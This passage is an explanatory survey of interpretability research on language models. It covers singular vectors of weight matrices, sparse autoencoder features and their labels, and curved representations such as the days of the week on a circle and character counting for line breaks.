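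The reply addresses the original plot but doesn't settle the matter. When singular values decline exponentially, the gaps between them shrink too, so later directions are easier to mix than earlier ones. Feed-forward matrices have up to 1,024 singular values, and Millidge described their decline as a power law, in which neighbouring values become closer even relative to their size. This may be partly why lists past the hundredth direction are unreadable. One could test this directly by adding a little noise to the weights, or comparing two training runs, and checking which lists stay largely the same.

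A list with a clear subject is some evidence that its direction isn't a mixture, since a mixture of dogs and rain should list words about both. This evidence is weaker in an attention head that deals with one general subject. If we rotated the directions for lawsuits and prisons so that each became a mixture of the two, both lists would still be about law, and people would probably find names for them.

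### Whether edits follow the lists

If a direction promotes the word *fire*, removing it should make *fire* less likely. Setting a direction's singular value to zero removes it from the matrix. Millidge and Black did this to the *fire* direction of one head, using a prompt that called for the word. The probability of *fire* fell much more than when they removed other directions, and removing the *ice* direction raised it. But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers contribute to the same prediction.

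Manvi and Tajreen tested the predictions across the whole vocabulary. They added a direction from their block method to the residual stream at one layer and averaged the change in every token's score over up to eight texts. They then used rank correlation to compare the order of tokens by this change with their order in the direction's projection. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

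| Layers | Feed-forward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 (last) | 0.91 | 0.75 |

The 0.91 correlation is unsurprising, because almost nothing happens between the last feed-forward layer and the unembedding matrix. The low correlations are more informative. In the first six layers, the projection of a feed-forward direction predicts practically nothing about the effect of adding it, since later layers transform the change. A token list from an early layer may therefore not match the effect on the output, even if the list is perfectly readable. Manvi and Tajreen report that every matrix in every layer passed their tests, but they required a correlation of only 0.05 (or a similarly small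 overlap between the top 20 tokens) and exempted the first six layers.

### Which directions a task uses

A list of tokens also doesn't show when the model uses the direction. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied this in *Beyond Components*, using GPT-2 small on three tasks: working out which of two named people receives something, choosing *he* or *she* after an unfinished sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", and completing a date so that it is later than one already given.

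They decomposed the attention and feed-forward matrices and learned a number *m* between 0 and 1 for each singular direction. A direction with *m* = 1 receives its normal input. With *m* = 0, it receives the input from an altered prompt that has a different answer. Training minimises

KL(original, masked) + λ × (sum of all *m*)

where KL measures how far the new predictions are from the original ones, and λ sets the pressure to switch directions off.

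| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked and full | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's name | 9% | 0.70 and 0.79 | 77% |
| Pronoun | 3% | 0.75 and 0.77 | 86% |
| Later date | 5% | not given | 33% |

The result for pronouns is impressive. For dates, the masked model usually gives a different answer, though many dates can be correct. The directions this training selected also reproduced the model's predictions much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values.

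A direction can have feminine pronouns as its top tokens and a large singular value without being how the model chooses *she*. One direction in the last layer has the top tokens *herself*, *Her*, *her* and *hers*, and its singular value of 22.07 is the largest among the pronoun directions that Ahmad and colleagues list. It does push towards feminine words, as its tokens suggest, but by roughly the same amount whoever the sentence is about. Its average activation, the dot product with its input direction, is 0.755 when the right answer is *he* and 0.774 when it is *she*, and its *m* is almost zero. Another direction with nearly the same tokens has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activation goes from −0.273 for *he* to 0.652 for *she*. If we multiply the difference in activation by the singular value, the first direction changes by 0.4 between the two contexts and the second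 by 8.5.

Ahmad and colleagues then edited the directions that do distinguish the contexts, replacing each activation with its average for the opposite pronoun. This switched 83.5% of the model's *he* answers to *she*, but only 4.7% of its *she* answers to *he*. Doubling the singular values as well raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five raised both to 100%. The unamplified result is the better guide because the edit was added to the final residual stream, just before the unembedding matrix, where a large enough change towards *she* is bound to produce *she*. The lists correctly predict the direction of the change, but these few directions don't account for all of the model's choice, especially when the answer is *she*.

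Ahmad and colleagues also interpreted query-key matrices, where Millidge and Black's lists had mostly failed, by looking at which words in the prompts scored high or low on a direction. In one head, a direction averaged +3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs such as *went* and *gave*. The top direction picked out the first token of the text. This approach needs example texts, so it loses the advantage of reading the weights alone. They acknowledged that they had no formal reason to expect singular directions to correspond to separate functions.

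*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) relies on the same assumption for feed-forward matrices. The method pairs each direction that detects a pattern with the direction it writes, and calculates how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that in the GPT-2 family this finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods such as sparse autoencoders, which have to train a second network. The SVD also reproduces the weights exactly, but that doesn't make its directions the right units. It also can't find more directions than the matrix's rank, even if the model stores many more features.

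### Learned information in the smallest singular values

Most of these lists come from the largest singular values, but those directions may not have the largest effect on the model's output, which also depends on the vectors that the matrix multiplies. If the singular value is 0.3 and the typical dot product with the input is 20, the direction adds 6 to the output. With a singular value of 3 and a dot product of 1, it adds only 3. The Eckart–Young theorem shows that dropping the smallest singular values changes the matrix least, but it measures the change in the matrix's entries, not in the model's output.

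In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) looked for learned information in singular values of all sizes. The singular values of a large random matrix fall between two limits that depend on its shape. For a matrix four times as wide as it is high, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times a constant. Training starts from random weights, so values outside the limits are a sign of learning. A value of 0.2 times the constant, for example, means that training has weakened the matrix's effect along the corresponding singular vector.

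In the feed-forward matrices of Pythia, a small open language model, Staats and colleagues found singular values both above and below the range expected for a random matrix. The corresponding directions matched the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, while directions with intermediate singular values matched them much less. The matrices that produce the attention output were close to random and showed little such match.

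They then sorted the singular values of each matrix into tenths, removed one tenth at a time from all matrices of a type, and measured how much worse Pythia predicted text. Removing the largest tenth always did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did steadily less damage. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The pattern isn't universal, since one of the feed-forward matrices in the larger model Llama-8B had no unusually small values.

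Small singular values may matter even more after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. BERT's accuracy fell sharply when Staats and colleagues trained it to answer yes-or-no questions and then removed the smallest tenth of its singular values, but hardly changed when they removed them before the training. They concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through the small values and warned that compressing a model could undo training meant to make it safe, though they didn't test such training. But a model trained after the removal can also learn to compensate for it, so the comparison doesn't show where the effects of fine-tuning are stored.

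The result for Pythia is a problem for anyone trying to interpret the weights. The top 50 directions are about 5% of the 1,024 in a feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 medium, and Millidge and Black could interpret little beyond the first hundred. If GPT-2 resembles Pythia, the hundred or so smallest directions matter more to its predictions than a hundred from the middle, and nobody has a readable list for them.

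## Sparse autoencoders and their labelled features

The SVD of a weight matrix in GPT-2 medium gives at most 1,024 directions that can be compared with words. Even if each had a readable list of tokens, there would probably be too few, because the model can write about thousands of people, places and subjects. If each of these has its own direction, the directions can't all be orthogonal.

### More features than dimensions

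A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually orthogonal directions, but many more that are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√*d* in size, which is 1/64, or 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A set of 100,000 random directions in that space contains about 5 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1.

Superposition, the storage of more features than dimensions, uses such directions, so the features interfere with one another. If one feature is present with strength 1, measuring along the direction of an absent feature gives about 0.016 instead of 0. If 100 features are present, their errors partly cancel but still typically add up to about 0.16. Superposition therefore requires most features to be absent at any one time.

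Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. They trained networks to squeeze 20 numbers into 5 and then recover all 20. Each number stood for a feature, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. One network was linear, computing *h* = W*x* and rebuilding *x* as Wᵀ*h* + *b*. However rare the features were, it stored the five most important ones and lost the rest, much as principal component analysis would. The other network added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

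*x*′ = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*)

This network also stored only five features when they were always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more, at first by giving pairs of them opposite directions.

The ReLU lets two features share a single line, one at +1 and the other at −1. If only the first is present, the network stores 1. Reading it back gives 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both are right. If both features are present, they cancel, and the network loses both. But if each occurs independently one time in a hundred, this happens only once in 10,000 cases.

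The SVD can't list features stored in this way. On the line with two features, it finds one axis, with a different feature at each end. If a network spaces five equally common features evenly around a circle, the stored vectors vary equally in every direction. The two axes are then as arbitrary as in the tie between *flower* and the vehicle words. Whichever axes the SVD returns, at most one of the five features lies on them.

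### Learning a longer list

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions that can be much longer than the number of dimensions. It has an encoder, which decides how much of each direction an activation *x* contains, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those amounts:

*f* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = W_dec *f* + *b*_dec

The vector *f* has one non-negative number for each entry in the list. The columns of W_dec are the directions. The decoder multiplies each column by its number in *f*, adds up the results, and adds the fixed vector *b*_dec. Researchers usually call the entries features, although they need to find out whether each one stands for one property.

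With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild the same activation. Training therefore minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum over all *i* of *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖)

where *d*ᵢ is the *i*th column of W_dec. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours using few directions, with λ setting how strongly. Multiplying *f*ᵢ by the length of *d*ᵢ stops the SAE from evading the penalty by making the amounts tiny and the directions long. Another common design, TopK, has no penalty and simply sets all but the *k* largest numbers in *f* to zero.

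An SAE with the directions +1 and −1 would recover both features on the line, but in a language model nobody knows the right list of directions beforehand.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Early SAEs for language models were trained on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

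One of these is number 31,164,353. The texts that activate it most strongly mention the Golden Gate Bridge, which gives the feature its label. One notes the huge park next to the bridge, and another compares it with a bridge of similar colour. The feature activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions, so the label fits the strongest activations best. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text.

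To check the label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. It rated those with strong activations as highly consistent with the label. They also tested whether the feature affects what the model they were studying writes, by holding this one feature at a chosen value in the SAE's part of the activation. With the feature at ten times its normal maximum, that model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

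This shows that the direction influences the output as the label implies, but not what the feature contributes at ordinary strength, which may be much less. Templeton and colleagues also chose this example because it was easy to interpret.

### Labels written by language models

No team could read the texts for 12 million features. Researchers therefore give a language model the texts that activate a feature most, with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short label. They then test the label by having a model use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three versions of this test:

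- In simulation, the model predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. This is expensive.
- In detection, the model picks out the texts that contain tokens on which the feature is active.
- In fuzzing, someone marks the active tokens in some examples and inactive ones in others, and the model says which examples have the right tokens marked.

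Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used detection to score feature labels for SAEs with 32,768 features, testing each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so many of these labels are informative but far from exact.

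A label that is too broad can still score highly. If the inactive texts are a random selection, few of them mention any bridge, so "bridges" would separate them from texts about the Golden Gate Bridge almost as well as the exact name. The same label could then score well for several features. The score also measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active, and a feature can be active on the texts its label describes without much effect on the output.

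### Readable features from random networks

It can also be unclear whether the network learned the labelled feature at all. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version they randomised everything except the embedding and unembedding matrices, and in another they randomised those as well. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

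The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest ones. Earlier work on a one-layer transformer had also found that such scores separate trained from random networks. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The scores then fell to near chance, which shows that they can be low when there is nothing consistent to label.

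A random network can pass because it treats the same word in a similar way each time. A feature that is active only on *forever* is easy to label and predict, and the network needs no training to produce it. Such a label is arguably still true, since the network does respond to that word, and Heap and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may faithfully reflect this simple processing. But the label then gives information about the text, while people usually read it as a discovery about what the model has learned.

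Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to one or a few tokens. A wide spread doesn't prove that a feature represents an abstract concept, since a feature that responded to a meaningless mixture of tokens would have a wide spread too. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every SAE with one trained on a random network, as Millidge and Black compared their singular vectors with those of a random matrix.

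### Splitting and merging

Earlier research found that one feature in a shorter SAE list can split into several in a longer one. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. The single broad label and the three narrower ones can all be right. But if SAEs found a model's real features, the longer list should contain everything in the shorter one, plus whatever the shorter one had missed.

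Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared lists ranging from 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They added features from a longer list to a shorter one, one at a time. A feature that improved the reconstruction held information the shorter list lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the shorter list already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. A feature's cosine with the nearest direction in the shorter list predicted fairly well whether adding it would help or hurt, so they sorted the features using a cutoff of 0.7.

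By this standard, 657 of the features in the list of 1,536 had no counterpart in the list of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest match in the shorter list was only about 0.3. Where this feature was active, the error in rebuilding activations rose by 0.59 for the SAE with the shorter list and by 0.29 for the SAE with the longer one. So a short list leaves out some subjects, as well as having broader labels.

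SAEs with longer lists also merge features. Suppose a network stores three colours and three shapes along six orthogonal directions of length 1. For a blue square with strength 1 for both properties, the sparsity penalty is 2 if the SAE uses separate directions for "blue" and "square". If it uses a single direction for "blue square", halfway between them, the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with room for nine entries can therefore reduce its penalty by listing all nine combinations, although the network uses only six properties. TopK similarly favours combinations, because each takes up one of the *k* places instead of two.

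Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to rebuild each original one. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test these breakdowns, they gave a language model the labels of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature's label from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

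The wrong options came from random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough to choose correctly. The second SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of the Einstein feature outside its named parts. Some parts are odd. For example, the feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities, which may reflect where technology companies have offices more than what Android is. The experiment shows that many features share components, but it doesn't establish that these components are the real units.

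*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every text about thunder also mentioned lightning, one direction for the pair would reconstruct the activations as accurately as two separate ones, with a lower sparsity penalty.

A feature's label can also become wrong because another feature covers some of the same cases, which researchers call absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a general feature for words starting with L stayed inactive on *lion*, apparently because a feature specific to *lion* already covered that word. Someone who relied on the general feature's label would conclude from its inactivity that the model hadn't registered the first letter of *lion*.

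### Different starting points

Two training runs can also produce different features when their lists are the same length. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then used a standard algorithm to pair the features one to one, maximizing the average cosine between partners. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

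Two SAE training runs shared only 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30%. Unlike the textbook SVD, SAE training can settle on many different solutions, and the starting weights affect which one it reaches.

The low figures apply to a widely used kind of SAE, but not to every SAE. SAEs with the penalty described above shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found that more than 90% of features in GPT-2 were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap.

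Features that more runs shared had better labels on average, but some of the less widely shared features clearly aren't just noise. One, whose label scored 0.87, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other run was active on fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. Each run missed some features that people can interpret.

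Paulo and Belrose found that the lists of features from different SAEs overlap less when the lists are longer. This fits the idea that an SAE can divide up the same activations in many ways, and that a longer list leaves more choices open. It fits less well with the idea that the model has a huge stock of real features and each SAE finds a different sample of them, because longer lists would then each contain a larger share of the stock and should overlap more.

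### The part that no list rebuilds

All these labels describe only what the SAE reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, the reconstruction error that Leask and colleagues measured fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152, but doubling the number of features again lowered it only to 1.14. When they put the largest SAE's reconstructions back into the model, predictions lost only 2% as much accuracy as when they replaced the activations with zeros. But setting a whole layer's activations to zero ruins the predictions, so 2% of that loss can still be noticeable.

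Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models, subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each activation, and looked for a single matrix that would predict the remainder from the original activation. For typical SAEs, the matrix predicted about half of the remainder, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72%. The predictable part behaves as if it contained features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, and it shrinks as the SAE's list of features gets longer.

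The other half is harder to reduce. In the middle layers, its size stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Allowing more active features reduced it, but also made each description longer and harder to read. Improving how the SAE chooses the amount of each feature lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left this half almost unchanged.

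Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each half to see whether the stubborn half contained ordinary features. The SAE for the stubborn half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its labels scored about 5 percentage points lower. These modest differences support the distinction but don't prove that the stubborn half has no features left to find. Both halves affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the stubborn half isn't harmless noise. Some of it may come from features that aren't straight directions, as researchers have found features that form circles and other curves.

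### Uses and new labels in 2026

Few of the researchers who found these problems think SAEs are useless. Leask and colleagues suggest trying lists of several lengths and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a list as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In a 2025 position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones.

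This defence is reasonable when a feature serves as a lead. If an SAE suggests that a model responds to Supreme Court citations, researchers can check this directly, and it doesn't matter that another run would have missed the feature. The defence fails when someone relies on a feature's absence. Some researchers had hoped that a full list of features would let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. A list without a feature for lying can't support that conclusion, because an SAE trained from a different random start might have found one. Finding such a feature doesn't show that the model will lie either, as Templeton and colleagues warned, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

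*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists unused and duplicated features, splitting, absorption and dependence on the random start among the known failings of SAEs. Labels are often poor too. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from an SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B, along with their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website. For 155 of the features, the texts that activated them most had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a label that described it. The figure covers only one layer and depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a pattern, but it suggests that few features are as clear and well labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

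Meng and colleagues then trained a language model to write a label from the feature's direction alone, without seeing any texts. They scaled the direction to a fifth of the typical length of the model's activations at one layer, then added it to the activations there at the last few tokens of a prompt that ends by asking for the concept. They trained only the layers after that one, using up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a strict filter. With the trained model, researchers can label a new feature without running a large collection of texts through the network to find examples.

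On features it wasn't trained on, the best version's output agreed with the Neuronpedia label in 52%, 56% and 81% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% for the same model without training. The trained version also worked on another SAE for the same layer, with agreement of 57% to 66%. Agreement was lower for directions from later layers. With 24,000 training labels, it was 25% to 52% near the end of the model, perhaps because fewer layers remained to turn the direction into words.

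Two features of the test raise these figures. The test features had passed the same kind of filter, which most features would fail, and the judge counted a label as agreeing with the reference if it was broader, narrower or closely associated. Meng and colleagues describe labels based on example texts as superficial and present theirs as closer to what the model represents. But their system learned from such labels and its score measures agreement with them, so the score can't show that its own labels are any closer.

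A few cases are more encouraging. When Meng and colleagues added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee", so it doesn't just look up a stored label for each direction. Another feature had the Neuronpedia label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but in the texts that activated it most, the most active token was always *forever*. The new label, "forever", is more exact. However, an SAE can also find single-word features like this one in a random network.

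## Days of the week and line lengths stored as curves

A label such as "forever" describes one direction, which works well for a property that a text has more or less of. The days of the week form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday, and the answer to a question such as "What day is three days after Friday?" depends on that order. A network can store the order by arranging the vectors for the seven days in a circle. The order is then a property of all seven vectors together, so no single direction contains it.

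### A week on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day *n* at

(cos 2π*n*/7, sin 2π*n*/7)

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first number doesn't identify a day, because Tuesday and Sunday share it. The second is different for every day, but it puts Thursday (0.43) between Monday (0) and Tuesday (0.78). Other axes have the same problem, because projecting a circle onto a line always mixes days from its two halves. The SVD doesn't single out an axis either, because its two singular values are equal.

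The angles between the days reflect their order. Adjacent days have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart −0.22 and days three apart −0.90, whichever day you start from. "Three days later" is a turn through three sevenths of the circle, or about 154 degrees. The same turn takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week. If the days were on a straight line from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, three days after Friday would be 7, which is past the end of the line.

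### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, because the sparsity penalty discourages it from using the same two directions for every point. They therefore grouped the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, all in calendar order, and circles for days and months in Mistral.

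Engels and colleagues also needed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is more than two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split this way. A circle doesn't, because each coordinate restricts the other. On a unit circle, if one is 1, the other has to be 0. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so they scored about 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by how nearly they met it. The three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. They couldn't say why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such features may be rare, or people may fail to recognise them.

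A circle on a plot might have no effect on what the model does, so the models were tested on questions such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of 144 questions about months and 29 of 49 about days of the week, and Mistral answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 10 and 8 correctly.

They then intervened on Llama and Mistral at the token for the starting day or month. They moved the activation's point on the circle to a different day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole activation from a question about that day. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

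### What the model does with the circle

So both models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't necessarily find the answer by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses ordinary addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts that to February.

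The evidence for this is quite direct. When researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from month questions into sums, the model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an unexplained 100 added) and never named a month. The sum is present by layer 18, but the circle for the answer doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. On shorter intervals, most of the model's mistakes were on questions that go past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. These should be no harder than the rest if the model found its answers by rotating around a circle.

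The model does the addition using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 7 or 12. The calendar circle therefore accurately shows how the model stores months, but it is misleading about how the model calculates with them.

It is also unclear whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the angle represented time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for the days in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along the curve made the model's answers go through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made them jump between non-adjacent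 days.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the same model represents the days as seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them. Clock times turned the vector for a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases like "notably dusty" did, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector up to halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

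Gupta and colleagues also found that the smooth transitions depend on intervening near the output. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the model's predictions barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. In ordinary web text, the vectors formed seven clusters once the researchers removed the shift that the context gives all seven days. The formula for the circle gives a position for *n* = 2.5, but the model doesn't seem to use that position. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that days of the week may be a special case because there are only seven, and that a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently.

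### Counting the characters in a line

Line length can take many more values than the day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to work out the current line's length, the maximum line width, and whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, *aluminum*, needs nine characters including the space before it, so the model should start a new line.

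The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length and only a few dimensions. A straight line would require either very long vectors for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring ones, and a separate orthogonal direction for each count would require 150 dimensions.

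A linear formula that predicts the count from the activation still explains 98.5% of the count's variation. So an accurate linear formula doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

The activation at each line break represents the line width on a similar curve. An attention head compares the current count with the width by multiplying each by a different matrix and taking the dot product. Before this multiplication, the cosine between a count and a width is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

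A circle shows why turning a curve is useful here. Put count *i* at angle *i*θ and width *k* at angle *k*θ, with θ small enough that the counts don't go all the way round. Turning the count by εθ and taking the dot product gives

cos((*k* − *i* − ε)θ)

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If counts and widths lay on a straight line, it would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which grows with both and has no peak near the end of the line.

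The model uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, because a single head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Their combined output separates all the values. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly orthogonal directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a score based on this boundary ranked a random line break above a random other token 91% of the time.

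Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by removing its six dimensions from an early layer. The removal had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average vectors for other counts. Changing only these six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line before *aluminum*.

In another test, the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt because some of the counting heads also attend to this string, which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. This disrupted the prediction of a line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. The line break usually remained the most likely token, and most of the strings that did disrupt it looked like code or separators. These results are good evidence for the heads' role, although the researchers don't explain how the model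 combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

### What labels do to a curve

The researchers first noticed the character count through ten features from a large learned dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder. One was active when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. These labels are accurate, and combining the two or three features active at any point closely reconstructs the curve. But the labels don't show how far apart the features' directions are, or that an attention head can shift the whole set by one offset.

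This loss is easy to miss with days, because someone who reads the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" already knows the order of the week. They would imagine the same order even if the model had stored the seven days at random.

The labels can also be hard to write. Gurnee and colleagues initially saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on artificial texts. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels often miss the role of such features in counting.

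In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found that autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B spread curves over more features than necessary. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to years with the same last digit, while others responded to years in the same decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why two training runs learn different features, since the same curve can be divided in many ways.

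I think the curve can still be translated, because an equation can convey what the labels leave out. Anyone who can read the formula for the circle can recover every angle and distance, and a diagram with seven labelled points shows the same thing. The sentence "The days are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order" also works. A description loses the shape when it only gives each direction its own label.

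An equation has to be tested like any other translation. The even circle puts adjacent days 51.4 degrees apart, but Llama's actual spacing ranges from 44 to 60 degrees, so the circle is off by up to about 8 degrees per step. The character-count curve is harder to draw because it needs six dimensions, so Gurnee and colleagues showed it in two three-dimensional plots. They could find the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for and could calculate it for any text. They expect such curves to be much harder to find for concepts without an obvious scale.

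### One curve or many directions

Many researchers assume that each concept has its own direction and that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions. Engels and colleagues reject only the first assumption. They agree that a circle lies in a flat plane and is added to other features in the usual way, so the dispute is partly about what to call a feature.

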